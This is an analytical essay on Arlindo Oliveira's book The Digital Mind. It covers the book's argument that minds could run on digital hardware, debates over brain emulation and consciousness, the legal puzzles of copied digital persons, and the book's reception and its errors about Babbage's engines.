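# Arlindo Oliveira's The Digital Mind: its argument, its reception and how its claims have held up

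## What does The Digital Mind argue, and how does it build the case?

*The Digital Mind*, subtitled *How Science Is Redefining Humanity*, is a popular science book by the Portuguese computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira. It argues that computers, living cells and brains all process information, and that minds could therefore one day run on digital hardware. Oliveira uses "digital mind" for an intelligent and conscious system running on such hardware, whether engineers design it from scratch or copy it from a brain. MIT Press published the hardcover and e-book on 17 March 2017 and the paperback on 9 March 2018. The book has 317 pages, including references and index. Nine of its twelve chapters, about three quarters of the main text, give background on computing, biology and the brain, and the discussion of artificial minds begins on page 219.

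Oliveira earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994 with a thesis on inductive learning, which means inferring general rules from examples. Oliveira then did research in machine learning, computational biology and computer architecture, according to the biography attached to Oliveira's talk *Digital Minds* (2017). From 2012 to 2019, Oliveira was president of Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon.

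### The argument in outline

Lisa Bellantoni of Albright College, in a 2017 review also headed *The Digital Mind*, gives the clearest short account of the thesis. Put together with Oliveira's own chapter abstracts, it yields an argument of this shape:

1. Brains process information, and having a mind consists in processing information in the right way.
2. A computer could carry out the processing that a brain does.
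3. Computation does not depend on the material that carries it out.
4. So a mind could run on digital hardware.

Philosophers call the idea behind this substrate independence, meaning that a mind depends on how information is processed and not on what processes it. According to Bellantoni, Oliveira holds that brains, cells and transistors all execute algorithms, and that nothing about the brain's biology rules out, in principle, doing the same in silicon.

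The premises are of different kinds. Premise 1 combines an empirical claim with a philosophical one. The empirical claim, that neurons take in signals, combine them and pass signals on, is hardly in dispute. The philosophical claim is that a mind is nothing more than this processing. Someone who thinks a mind needs living tissue could reject that claim and still accept every measurement ever made of a neuron. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about physics, that everything in the brain's workings can be computed. Premise 3 is close to mathematics, and few people contest it, but it is about computation and applies to minds only if the philosophical claim in premise 1 is accepted.

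None of these steps includes a date, a cost or a method. At most, they could establish that no law of nature forbids a digital mind, which would still be true if nobody ever built one. Oliveira sometimes goes further. Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira launches a book on digital minds* reports that, shortly before the book's launch event in May 2017, Oliveira said that digital minds will come into existence and added that "many years from now they may be our descendants". The abstract of Oliveira's talk a month earlier referred only to a "possibility". The claim that digital minds will exist needs a second argument, about the pace of technology, which opens the book.

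### Chapters 1 to 3: the pace of technology

Chapter 1 introduces the Red Queen effect, named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* in whose country Alice has to run to stay where she is. In the abstracts of *The Digital Mind*, Oliveira applies the idea to technology, arguing that a system must keep developing or become obsolete because everything around it is developing too. He expects computing and biotechnology to combine to bring faster change in the coming decades than in the last ones.

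In Chapter 2, Oliveira traces technology from prehistoric tools through the agricultural and industrial revolutions to information technology, and argues that its development tends to follow an exponential curve. He writes that exponential growth usually falls short of people's expectations at first and exceeds them later. This mismatch arises because people tend to expect linear growth.

Suppose, for example, that a device's capacity doubles every two years. After ten years it has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting value, and after forty years it has doubled twenty times, to about a million times its starting value. Now suppose a forecaster hears, correctly, that the device will be a thousand times better in twenty years, but imagines it improving by the same amount each year.

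| Years from the start | Doubling every two years | The forecaster's straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | about 510 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 32,768 | about 1,540 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | about 2,050 |

At year ten, the device has a sixteenth of the capacity the forecaster predicted with a straight line, and it looks like a failure. At year forty, it has about five hundred times the predicted capacity, though it has followed the same growth curve throughout.

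The history of AI offers a possible example of the early disappointment in Oliveira's pattern. Eliasmith (2015), in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, recalls that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The case fits the pattern, but the simpler explanation that Simon and Newell were optimists fits equally well.

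Chapter 3 covers the physics and engineering behind the curve. It begins with Maxwell's four equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, then moves through twentieth-century physics to transistors, chips and microprocessors, and finally to the internet and the digital economy. The part on transistors and chips is the longest, at eleven pages according to the table of contents. The doubling happened because manufacturers kept fitting more and smaller transistors onto a chip.

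### Chapters 4 and 5: computing and learning

Chapter 4 supports premises 2 and 3 with a history of computing from Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine to Alan Turing, in which one reviewer found mistakes. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Turing proved that a single machine of this type, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. Luís Moniz Pereira, in *Turing is among us*, identifies the universal machine with what people now call a digital computer. The best-supported part of premise 3 is that a program does the same work on relays, valves or silicon.

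Pereira also points to Turing's proof that this definition of computability is equivalent to other, more abstract ones. The chapter ends with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable. A main reason to believe it is that definitions that look so different agree. It remains a thesis rather than a theorem because "computable" is an informal term here, meaning roughly what a person could work out by following rules with pencil, paper and unlimited patience.

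Premise 2 requires that a Turing machine could reproduce what a physical brain does, to whatever accuracy matters. This does not follow from the Church–Turing thesis, which does not claim that everything in nature is computable. Philosophers of computing treat that broader claim as a separate proposition, the physical Church–Turing thesis, and its truth depends on physics. The argument needs this claim, or at least the part about brains, to get from the end of chapter 4 to the conclusion.

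The same chapter has ten pages on computability and the paradoxes of infinity and ten more on algorithms and complexity. Both subjects show limits on what computers can do. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, while the functions one might want to compute form a larger infinity. Most functions therefore have no program. Complexity theory studies how the work grows with the size of the problem. If the number of steps doubles with each item added, a hundred items take about 10^30 steps, so the problem is computable in principle but takes too long to solve in practice.

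In chapter 5, the closest to his own research, Oliveira asks whether a computer can become intelligent. He focuses on machine learning, in which a program improves from data instead of following rules written for each case, and covers neural networks, decision trees and Bayesian learning. Bayesian learning uses Thomas Bayes's eighteenth-century formula, which states that the probability of a hypothesis given the data is proportional to its probability before the data multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. In his review for Popular Science Books, *The Digital Mind* (2017), Brian Clegg thought that Oliveira was dismissive of the older tradition of hand-written symbolic rules.

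The preference matters to the argument because people could build an intelligent learning system without first knowing a complete set of explicit rules for intelligence. Oliveira closes the chapter by calling the brain "a very sophisticated statistical machine" that serves its owner's survival. This puts brains and learning programs in one category before the book discusses neurons.

### Chapters 6 to 9: cells and brains

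Chapter 6 extends the idea of an algorithm to life as a whole. Oliveira describes evolution as an algorithm that has run for more than four billion years, working on digital sequences written in DNA and producing first single cells without a nucleus, then complex cells, then bodies and brains. The publisher's description calls natural selection "the ultimate algorithm". Evolution serves as an existence proof in his case: a process without foresight made minds out of ordinary matter, so making minds cannot require anything beyond it.

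A genome is digital in a strict sense, because it is a text in four letters. It doesn't follow that the brain it helps to grow is digital too, though a reader could easily take that from the chapter. A neuron's electrical spike is more or less all-or-nothing, but the timing of spikes and the strength of the connections vary continuously. "Algorithm" is also a loose word for natural selection, which has no specified input and no end point.

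Chapter 7, "Biology Meets Computation", covers genome sequencing and the networks of interacting parts inside organisms, then emulated life, "digital animals" and synthetic biology. Sequencing turns an organism into data, and the study of networks turns that data into a model that a computer can run. The order of topics in Oliveira's contents shows that the chapter treats simulating whole organisms as an intermediate step towards simulating brains.

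Chapter 8 covers the brain. According to its abstract, Oliveira explains how neurons send and receive electrical signals, uses the visual cortex to show how a network processes signals, and then describes how brains organise themselves, change and store memories. The abstract highlights Hebb's rule, under which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. In the rule's simplest mathematical form, the change in strength equals a small constant times the activity of the first neuron times the activity of the second. The rule is therefore simple to program, and it resembles the weight adjustments in the artificial networks of chapter 5. Of all the background chapters, this one gives the most support to the empirical half of premise 1. It also refers to the "few known mechanisms" by which brains organise themselves, which is candid given the book's thesis.

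Chapter 9 describes how researchers study brains, using imaging for living ones and electron microscopy for the fine structure of sliced tissue. It ends with simulations of pieces of brain tissue, which Oliveira uses to compare the computational efficiency of brains and the computers simulating them. This comparison links the argument from principle to the argument from pace, because the size of the efficiency gap determines how many doublings a digital brain would need.

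### Would a simulated mind be a mind?

A simulation usually lacks the properties of the thing it simulates. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle objected that we have no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to understand anything than to expect a computer model of a rainstorm to leave us wet. His main argument imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, well enough that readers outside take the answers for a native speaker's. Since the person runs the program without understanding any Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

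The best computationalist reply comes from another philosopher, David Chalmers, who grants that simulated rain isn't wet but denies that the same reasoning applies to consciousness. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, but other properties depend only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, and any system that reproduces the pattern has the property. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. To argue that consciousness is this second kind of property, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded along the way, the person would go on sincerely reporting vivid colours while seeing almost none, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that judgement and experience could differ so completely.

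The reply seems sufficient for intelligence, since a machine that solves a problem has actually solved it. It is weaker for consciousness because it relies on what is hard to believe and assumes that chips can match every neuron, which repeats premise 2. Oliveira's definition requires both intelligence and consciousness, so the book also has to make the harder case for consciousness. Chapter 10 devotes ten pages to the subject.

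Edward Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, disputes premise 2 in *Plato and the Nerd*, which MIT Press published in the same year as Oliveira's book. He argues that the evidence for cognition as digital computation is weak. Part of his case uses the counting argument from computability theory against the premise. The set of digital programs is infinite, but the set of continuous processes is a much larger infinity, so it would be remarkable if brains were limited to the smaller set. The usual reply is that neurons are noisy and a noisy signal carries only a limited amount of information, so a digital machine with enough precision can follow a neuron as closely as the noise allows. This shows that a digital machine might stand in for a brain as far as behaviour goes, which is all that Oliveira's conclusion requires. It does not show that a brain *is* a digital computer, and Lee is right that talk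 of brains "executing algorithms" treats the first claim as if it were the second.

The physicist Roger Penrose goes further than Lee and holds that consciousness involves quantum processes no computer can reproduce. Popular Science Books reports that Oliveira dismisses this by calling Penrose an "undercover dualist", somebody who secretly believes in a mind separate from matter, and Clegg objects that the label is wrong. Clegg has the stronger argument, because a physical process that no computer could reproduce would still be physical. Penrose's proposal contradicts premise 2 but is compatible with materialism. A better objection to it is that there is little evidence for such processes.

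### Will the growth go on?

A simpler objection to Oliveira's forecast is that exponential growth may not continue. He had good grounds for describing past growth as exponential, since the US National Research Council's *Catalyzing Inquiry at the Interface of Computing and Biology* (2005) put the doubling times of both computing and biology at around one to two years. But growth that later levels off also looks exponential in its early stages, and the early figures do not show where the limit is. Oliveira's history suggests that new technologies have tended to take over as old ones reached their limits, but this happened through luck or ingenuity and is not guaranteed to happen again.

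The dates also depend heavily on how quickly computing power doubles. Suppose, again only for illustration, that simulating a brain needs a hundred thousand times the computing power now available. Reaching that would take about seventeen doublings, or 34 years at one every two years. If each doubling took four years, it would take 68. Bellantoni reports that Oliveira allows several decades for adequate processing power even with exponential growth, but also that he predicts brain-like systems "soon". The publisher makes a stronger claim than either in the description accompanying The MIT Press Podcast's *The Digital Mind* (2023), which is that computers are already "almost as powerful as the human brain itself".

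Bellantoni finds three obstacles in the book. Two are technical, computing power and energy. The third is how little anyone understands about how brains work, and Bellantoni thinks it may be harder to overcome than the other two. Exponential progress in technology does not obviously help, because faster computers and better microscopes produce more data about brains, but no curve relates the amount of data to understanding. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, is similarly cautious about whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of one particular brain. The view that minds are computational supports the idea in principle, and well-funded work on mapping the brain's connections makes it look feasible in practice, but the optimism may be misplaced. This difficulty mostly affects attempts to copy a brain, which is only one of the three routes Oliveira goes on to consider. A program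 that learns from data, as in chapter 5, does not need a map of the brain.

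## What does the book say about building, recognising and living with digital minds?

In chapter 10, Oliveira considers three ways of building a digital mind, which differ in how much they take from the brain. Engineers designing a synthetic intelligence ignore the brain's structure. A neuromorphic system imitates the way neurons work without reproducing a particular brain, while whole-brain emulation copies one individual's brain and runs the copy on a computer. Bellantoni conflates the three in her review, describing neuromorphic systems as synthetic intelligences capable of whole-brain emulation. Oliveira distinguishes them in the chapter's abstract, which is better because the three approaches would fail for different reasons.

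### Synthetic and neuromorphic systems

In the contents list of Oliveira (2017), synthetic intelligence takes up nine pages, emulation eight and neuromorphic systems three. Lecturing to a mostly legal audience in *Inteligência Artificial*, Oliveira (2018) used a self-driving car to explain the synthetic method. The car's program takes in a camera image and has to produce only two numbers, the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the pedals. Nobody had managed to write such a program by hand, so engineers record what a human driver does in response to each image, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights in a neural network until its two numbers match the driver's.

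A system trained this way learns only one job, so the network that drives the car cannot read an X-ray. Oliveira told the lawyers that nobody then had any idea how to build something as flexible as a brain, though he would not rule it out within ten or thirty years. In a magazine article a year later, *Artificial general intelligence and whole brain emulation* (2019), he added that deep learning generalised badly from small amounts of data and usually failed to carry knowledge from one field to another. Even a machine without these faults would meet only half of his definition of a digital mind, and matching its outputs to examples would not show an engineer whether it was conscious.

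A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and uses much of its energy moving data between them, whereas a brain's synapses both store and transmit information. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by putting memory next to the computing elements, which send short pulses only when they have something to send. The Neurogrid board, built at Stanford, uses analogue signals inside each model neuron and digital ones between neurons. According to Live Science's *Energy Efficient Brain Simulator Outperforms Supercomputers*, it runs on 5 watts, compared with nearly 8 megawatts for the Sequoia supercomputer.

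That saving is real, but Neurogrid models only about a million neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. A board scaled up to match would need some 430 kilowatts, while the brain uses about 20 watts. The design problem is worse than the energy problem. Engineers have to decide which properties of neurons to imitate without knowing which ones produce intelligence, and even excellent artificial neurons do nothing useful until someone works out how to connect them.

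### Copying a brain

Emulation avoids that decision, at least in theory, by copying the connections along with everything else. In the lecture, Oliveira described how technicians would cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use a computer to rebuild the neurons and synapses in three dimensions. They would then attach an electrical model to every neuron and run the whole network. The only scanning technology with enough detail destroys the brain. Oliveira treats emulation as something of a fallback, suggesting it in the 2019 article "if everything else fails".

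Of the three obstacles that Bellantoni finds in the book, processing power is the easiest to quantify. In his lecture, Oliveira used modern figures in a comparison that he credited to the mathematician John von Neumann. A processor has about a billion transistors working in nanoseconds. A brain has about a million times as many synapses, but they work about a million times more slowly, so the raw capacities are roughly equal. The comparison favours the processor, because a transistor is only a switch and a single multiplication takes thousands of them. Oliveira said that the equality does not help, since nobody knows how to do the brain's processing directly and simulating it is inefficient.

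For illustration, the computing power needed to simulate a brain can be roughly estimated from its number of synapses, about 2 × 10^14. If each neuron fires once a second on average, about 2 × 10^14 signals cross synapses every second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's rate of internal communication at between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10^14 on a comparable measure, so this figure is reasonable. At ten arithmetic operations per signal, the simulation needs 2 × 10^15 operations a second. But a more detailed simulation might update every synapse ten thousand times a second whether or not a signal arrives, which would take 2 × 10^19. The choice of how much detail to include alone changes the estimate by about thirteen doublings of computing power, or 26 years at one doubling every two years.

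Actual simulations have had to leave out a lot. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) describes a run on 147,456 processors that covered about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses. The 4.5 percent figure fits the cortex, the brain's outer layer, better than the whole brain. Scaled up in proportion, a simulation of 100 percent would take more than three million such processors.

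Poor understanding of the brain is a different kind of obstacle, because it leaves open how much computing power and energy a copy would need. Advocates of emulation reply that nobody needs to understand the whole brain, only its components and how they interact. One of them, Anders Sandberg, gave even odds of success by 2064. Mandelbaum asks what the copy has to include. If a wiring diagram of the neurons is enough, emulation looks feasible, though extremely difficult to engineer. If the chemistry around the neurons matters too, it is much less clear how to proceed, and a molecule-by-molecule copy is out of reach on anything like Sandberg's timescale.

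Research on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to copy a brain. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published its complete wiring diagram in 1986. In 2018 Oliveira still considered a full simulation of the worm a long way off. He also said that nothing fundamental stands in the way, which may be true, but after three decades with the diagram, nobody had built a working copy of the worm's brain.

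### How would anyone recognise a digital mind?

Chapter 5 introduces the Turing test as an unbiased way of finding out whether a program is intelligent. In the lecture's version, a computer and a person sit behind a wall, and if we cannot tell them apart by talking to them, we have to accept that the computer is intelligent. Bellantoni reports that digital minds in the book would have to pass a test of this sort to count as minds, or as persons with a claim to moral rights. She also reports that Oliveira calls the usual versions of the test anthropocentric, meaning they measure likeness to humans.

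The test's bias affects some routes to a digital mind more than others. A successful emulation would pass almost automatically because it would talk like the person it copied, while a synthetic intelligence might have to pretend that it is slow at arithmetic and had a childhood. Oliveira expects that digital minds could have experiences radically unlike ours, and the test is most likely to reject the minds he finds most interesting. It can also wrongly pass a good mimic, and it was not designed to detect consciousness.

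Chapter 10 gives an overview of the problem of consciousness and some experiments on it. Experiments on people rely heavily on what the subjects report feeling, but a machine's reports may not be reliable. Mandelbaum argues that whether a machine could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when its content is available to many processes at once. A program could in principle meet either condition. On a biological theory, consciousness depends on features of living brains that a wiring diagram may omit. Mandelbaum thinks it plausible to define a belief by the job it does, but much less plausible to define the experience of seeing green that way.

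Clegg noticed that Oliveira describes only the singularity, in chapter 12, as speculation, and not conscious AI. Oliveira could well have described conscious AI that way too, given how open the questions about it are.

### Penrose and the "undercover dualist" charge

Roger Penrose's case against conscious computers starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, one can construct a true sentence that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that even if a mathematician's reasoning amounted to following such a set of rules, the mathematician could see that the corresponding sentence is true. Since the rules alone could not establish this, he concludes that mathematical understanding must be more than computation.

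If understanding is physical and no computer can reproduce it, some of the physics must be uncomputable. A conventional computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, however slowly, so Penrose looks instead to a future theory of quantum gravity and, with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, to microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. Aaronson's *Can computers become conscious?* treats the combination of Gödel, gravity and microtubules as familiar enough to list without explanation. Hameroff (2011) traces part of the idea to the discovery that anaesthetic makes microtubules in one small organism fall apart, which inspired a theory of anaesthesia in 1968. He concedes that this takes quite a bit more anaesthetic than anaesthetising the organism does.

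The weak step is the claim about the mathematician, who can see that the Gödel sentence is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody could be sure of that for rules complicated enough to describe a human brain. The physics also has problems. As Closer To Truth's *Virtual Immortality* points out, quantum indeterminacy exists in bricks as much as in brains, and the great majority of neuroscientists give quantum mechanics no special role in the mind.

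Either of these would have served Oliveira better than calling Penrose an "undercover dualist". Clegg rightly rejects that label, since microtubules are matter. It makes some sense as a guess that Penrose wants minds to be special and looked for physics that would make them so, but guessing at his motive doesn't answer his argument. If Penrose turned out to be right, digital minds would be impossible, though a machine using the same uncomputable physics might still have a mind.

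### One digital person becomes two

In Chapter 11, Oliveira assumes that digital minds exist and asks how the law would cope with "digital persons", who have rights and duties. He gives five pages to originals, copies and duplicates. An invented case shows the difficulty. Marta, a digital person, owns a flat, has signed a contract to translate a novel by June, and defrauded a bank last year. At noon on Monday a technician duplicates her, and both copies wake on new machines remembering all of it.

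Neither copy has a better claim to be the original. They can't both be identical to Marta, because then they would be identical to each other, and by Monday evening they are having different thoughts. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, not identity, and two people can both have that continuity with the same predecessor. Courts would still need to determine who owns the flat.

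The law could give each copy half of the property. Orion's Arm's *Copy Rights*, part of a collaborative science fiction project, suggests treating the copies as a kind of corporation, in which they have equal say over shared assets and which they could dissolve if they part ways. Another of its suggestions is to give rights only to the group, in which case erasing one copy would be no worse than vandalism.

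The contract entitles the publisher to one translation. Both copies could be liable for it until one delivers, and they could share the fee. A promise to work exclusively for one employer is harder, because one Marta could keep it while the other joined a competitor.

*Crime.* Conscious Entities (2015), a philosophy blog, describes a robot whose criminal program moves to a new body while a blameless program takes over the old body. If guilt follows the program, every copy is guilty of something that only one robot did. If guilt requires the same copy in the same body, a criminal can escape it by moving to a new body and wiping the old machine. Marta's copies both remember planning the fraud. A court that jails both punishes one crime twice, but if it jails neither, people can escape punishment by duplicating themselves.

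A workable rule would make both copies responsible for everything before noon on Monday, and each responsible only for her own acts after that. Company law already treats debts in a similar way when a firm splits in two. The bank would be repaid only once. But the rule works less well for prison sentences, which can't be divided like a debt, and it doesn't solve the problem of voting, where somebody could make a thousand copies the week before an election.

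All this assumes that Marta is a legal person. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) examine the television series *Upload*, in which a dying man, Nathan, accepts a company's terms of service while lying on a hospital trolley. His upload cannot own property, make contracts or go to court, and the company charges monthly fees for hosting him. Oliveira told the lawyers in 2018 that the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots, but that the Commission's response had included almost none of the Parliament's suggestions.

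### Backups, rollbacks and virtual worlds

A backup is a duplicate that nobody has switched on yet, and the delay creates its own problems. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious robot who dies in a parachuting accident in August and is restored from a copy made in March, losing five months. In July she had promised to give lectures in China, and the restored Shriya dreads giving them. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go, but perhaps not if the backup were five years old, and presumably not if it were from childhood.

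Suppose Shriya had also committed a crime in July. The restored Shriya could argue that if someone had started her up in March, alongside the original, nobody would blame her for what the original did in July. The only difference is that she started later. It's a good argument, but it would also let a person escape blame by backing up, committing a crime and restoring. A commenter on the essay's Substack version made this objection, pointing out that someone who didn't mind whether they carried on or were restored would have nothing to lose. The rule proposed for Marta also lets the restored Shriya off, so it would need an exception for people who plan the restoration in advance.

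Rollbacks, in which a living digital person deliberately returns to an earlier state, raise the same difficulty. Schwitzgebel imagines a depressed Shriya who ends her life so that a copy from before the depression can try again, and he asks whether that is suicide. He suspects that death would become a matter of degree, while legal questions mostly have yes-or-no answers. The "personality surgery" to which Oliveira gives four pages raises the same problem, since a person is still bound by her contracts after a small edit but arguably not after being edited beyond recognition.

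Oliveira also lists time travel among the possibilities. A digital mind could easily travel into the future, because it would notice no gap if somebody paused its program for a century. Being digital would not make travel into the past any easier.

Digital minds might also choose to live entirely in virtual reality. According to Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, such people could run at higher speed. At a thousand times normal speed, a digital person would experience a one-minute phone call to the physical world as nearly seventeen hours, so the two populations might soon communicate very little. The digital population would still depend on the physical one for electricity, and whoever owned the servers would have more power over the people living on them than a landlord has over a tenant.

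### The singularity and after

Chapter 12, "Speculations", begins with the technological singularity, which Oliveira describes as an event that would create a discontinuity in the evolution of technology. This is hard to reconcile with the exponential growth described in chapter 2. In the 2018 lecture he showed a graph of all the transistors ever made, with a sharp upturn around 2000. If the graph is extended by a decade, it looks flat in 2000 and turns up in 2010. An exponential curve seems to turn up near the end of the graph wherever the graph ends, so the upturn does not mark a special date.

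A true singularity needs faster-than-exponential growth. If technology x improves in proportion to its present level, dx/dt = kx, it grows exponentially but remains finite at every date. If it improves in proportion to the square of its level, dx/dt = kx², then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting level, and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). The usual argument for something like the second equation comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Oliveira cited in the lecture. A machine that thinks as flexibly as a human, but faster and with more data, would be the last invention people need to make, because it would make all the others, including better machines. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on whether each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

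Oliveira links the singularity to the hope of abolishing death by uploading, and discusses cryonics, the preservation of bodies until the technology arrives. Emulation makes cryonics less demanding, since the frozen brain only has to be readable and need not work again. But customers today are relying on freezing to preserve whatever matters, and nobody knows whether that is the wiring alone.

The book spends about two of its 317 pages on the dangers of superintelligence, which is enough to state the problem of how to deal with minds far above our own but hardly enough to work through an answer. In the lecture, Oliveira said that people like to picture intelligence as a scale with bacteria at the bottom and themselves at the top, and suggested that humans may be somewhere in the middle. He also wondered whether society might one day do better to let superintelligent systems handle regulation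 and even set political goals. He was more cautious in an interview with Azevedo (2019), *É muito difícil introduzir regras morais na inteligência artificial*, where he said that systems that learn from data have nowhere to write a moral rule. That seems a serious objection to putting them in charge.

The book spends five pages on Fermi's paradox, the question of why we have never met other intelligences if the galaxy contains many. Digital minds make the puzzle harder because they could sleep through a long voyage. At one per cent of the speed of light, a probe would cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Perhaps advanced civilisations retreat into virtual worlds and lose interest in travelling. Oliveira evidently found the idea of such voyages appealing, since Técnico's *In the Media*, an annotated list of his interviews, includes one from April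 2018 about digital minds as "a sort of insurance for the human race" that might make interstellar travel possible for our descendants.

When the book launched in May 2017, Oliveira told Técnico, "I don't know if digital minds will be our rivals or our partners", and said he hoped for partners. He also suggested that they may be our descendants. This suits an emulated brain better than a synthetic intelligence, which would inherit our data but not any person's memories. By 2019 he was applying the idea to artificial intelligences in general and was more definite, saying they would be partners in building the society of the future and also, "in a certain way", our descendants.

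## How was the book received, in English and in Portuguese?

The English edition had a modest reception. Lisa Bellantoni and Brian Clegg reviewed it in 2017. Both thought the last chapters were worth reading, but they disagreed about the nine before them. The book got more attention in Portugal, mostly after a translation came out that November, though much of the praise came from people close to Oliveira.

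### Two opinions of the first nine chapters

Bellantoni, a philosopher, reviewed the book for Metapsychology, an online journal of psychology and philosophy book reviews. She found it "eminently readable" and its accounts of neurons and brains "often fascinating", and ended with "Highly recommended". Clegg, a British popular science writer, gave it three stars out of five. He called it "an academic's idea of what a popular science book is like", with needless jargon, some incomprehensible explanations and references that interrupt the text. He thought the computing chapters were the best of the background material and the biology was rather dull. But he told readers to persist, because the later material on how to treat an artificial intelligence and the consequences of copying one was "genuinely interesting".

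The reviewers probably disagree because they wanted different things from the background chapters. Bellantoni is interested in what makes something a person, so a long account of how neurons and transistors work is useful preparation for him. References in the middle of a sentence are also normal in academic writing. Clegg writes and reviews popular science for a living, so he must have read the stories of Babbage and the genome many times and would judge a new version by how well the author tells it. Oliveira told Técnico in May 2017 that he wanted to give a "technical but accessible" view. Bellantoni thought the book was both, while Clegg found it more technical than accessible.

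Bellantoni calls the book clear, but her review conflates neuromorphic systems with whole-brain emulation, which gives some reason to doubt that it is. In the book's contents list, the short section on neuromorphic systems comes immediately before the one on whole-brain emulation, so readers could easily miss the distinction. The mistake may be entirely hers, but she was an attentive reader who liked the book.

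The review is more interesting on the closing chapters. Bellantoni points out that digital minds that teach themselves may come to process information in ways as mysterious to us as our own thinking. She asks whether people who then refuse to call such minds persons will have redefined the word. That depends on what it meant before. If a person is any being that reasons and acts for its own purposes, excluding a machine that does both would change the definition, but if "person" always meant a human being, the change would come from including the machine. People who would accept such machines as persons therefore have as much to justify as those who would refuse, though Bellantoni's question puts the burden on those who refuse.

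Clegg noticed that Oliveira did not label conscious AI as speculation, but Oliveira seems to have known how large a step consciousness was. In the one passage from the book quoted on Goodreads' *The Digital Mind Quotes*, he grants that a program can reason, play chess and drive a vehicle, but says we would be "hard pressed to believe" that it has free will or fears its own death. He may be describing a common reaction rather than his own view. Even so, Clegg's observation looks more like a complaint about labelling than evidence that Oliveira thought consciousness was easy to achieve.

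Bellantoni's and Clegg's reviews are useful on how the book reads, but they hardly test its thesis. Neither examines the philosophical premise on which the rest of the book depends, that processing information in the right way is enough to have a mind. Bellantoni reports it as Oliveira's view and moves on to the practical obstacles. Clegg defends Penrose against the charge of dualism without saying whether he thinks Penrose is right.

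Georgina Edwards also reviewed the book for Chemistry World, the Royal Society of Chemistry's magazine. On her author page, the magazine introduces the review by asking what will happen to society "when brains and computers become indistinguishable". The word "when" implies that Oliveira's forecast will come true, and "indistinguishable" fits only some of the minds he describes, since he expects others to have experiences quite unlike ours.

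Ordinary readers were lukewarm, giving the book an average of 3.55 out of five across 91 Goodreads ratings. AudiobooksNow's *The Digital Mind, Arlindo Oliveira*, a shop page for the audiobook, reprints the openings of five Goodreads comments. One of them, by "Brian", begins with the same sentences as Clegg's review, so it is evidently also by Clegg. A reader in 2023 liked the last two chapters best and got lost in the explanation of Turing machines. Another, writing in Portuguese in 2018, called it a great book but a bit too technical for the general public. Five comments are not much to go on, but these two readers had the same trouble with the background as Clegg.

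### Babbage's two engines

Clegg's most serious complaint is about the history of computing. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed two kinds of calculating machine in the nineteenth century, the difference engine and the Analytical Engine. Clegg quotes Oliveira as writing that Babbage developed "the first working mechanical computer", which used punched cards. Clegg also reports that Oliveira describes a working Analytical Engine, made in 1992, as being in the Science Museum in London.

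Clegg is right that both statements are false. Neither Babbage nor anyone since has completed an Analytical Engine. The machine in the museum is his Difference Engine No. 2, a calculator that uses no punched cards. The museum's engineers finished its calculating section in 1991, so the date seems slightly off too.

A difference engine can only produce tables of polynomials, and it does so by addition alone. For example, the gaps between the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7, each 2 larger than the one before. To get the next square, the machine adds 2 to the last gap, which makes 9, and then adds 9 to 16, which makes 25. It can continue for as long as someone turns the handle. More complicated polynomials need more columns of gaps, and Difference Engine No. 2 has enough for powers up to the seventh.

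Babbage designed the Analytical Engine to do far more. It had a "store" to hold numbers and a "mill" to do arithmetic on them, and punched cards determined which operation came next. It could repeat a set of steps, or choose between steps according to an earlier result. With enough memory, such a machine could carry out any computation that a modern computer can. Oliveira confuses the two machines in the one chapter where the difference matters, his fourth, which is titled "The Universal Machine" and begins with four pages on the Analytical Engine.

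The mistake doesn't damage the argument from principle. Turing's proof that one machine can imitate all the others is mathematical, and would hold even if nobody had ever built a computer. The claim that computation is independent of its material doesn't depend on a Victorian example either. The real Difference Engine gives this claim some modest support, because its brass wheels produce the same table of squares as a laptop.

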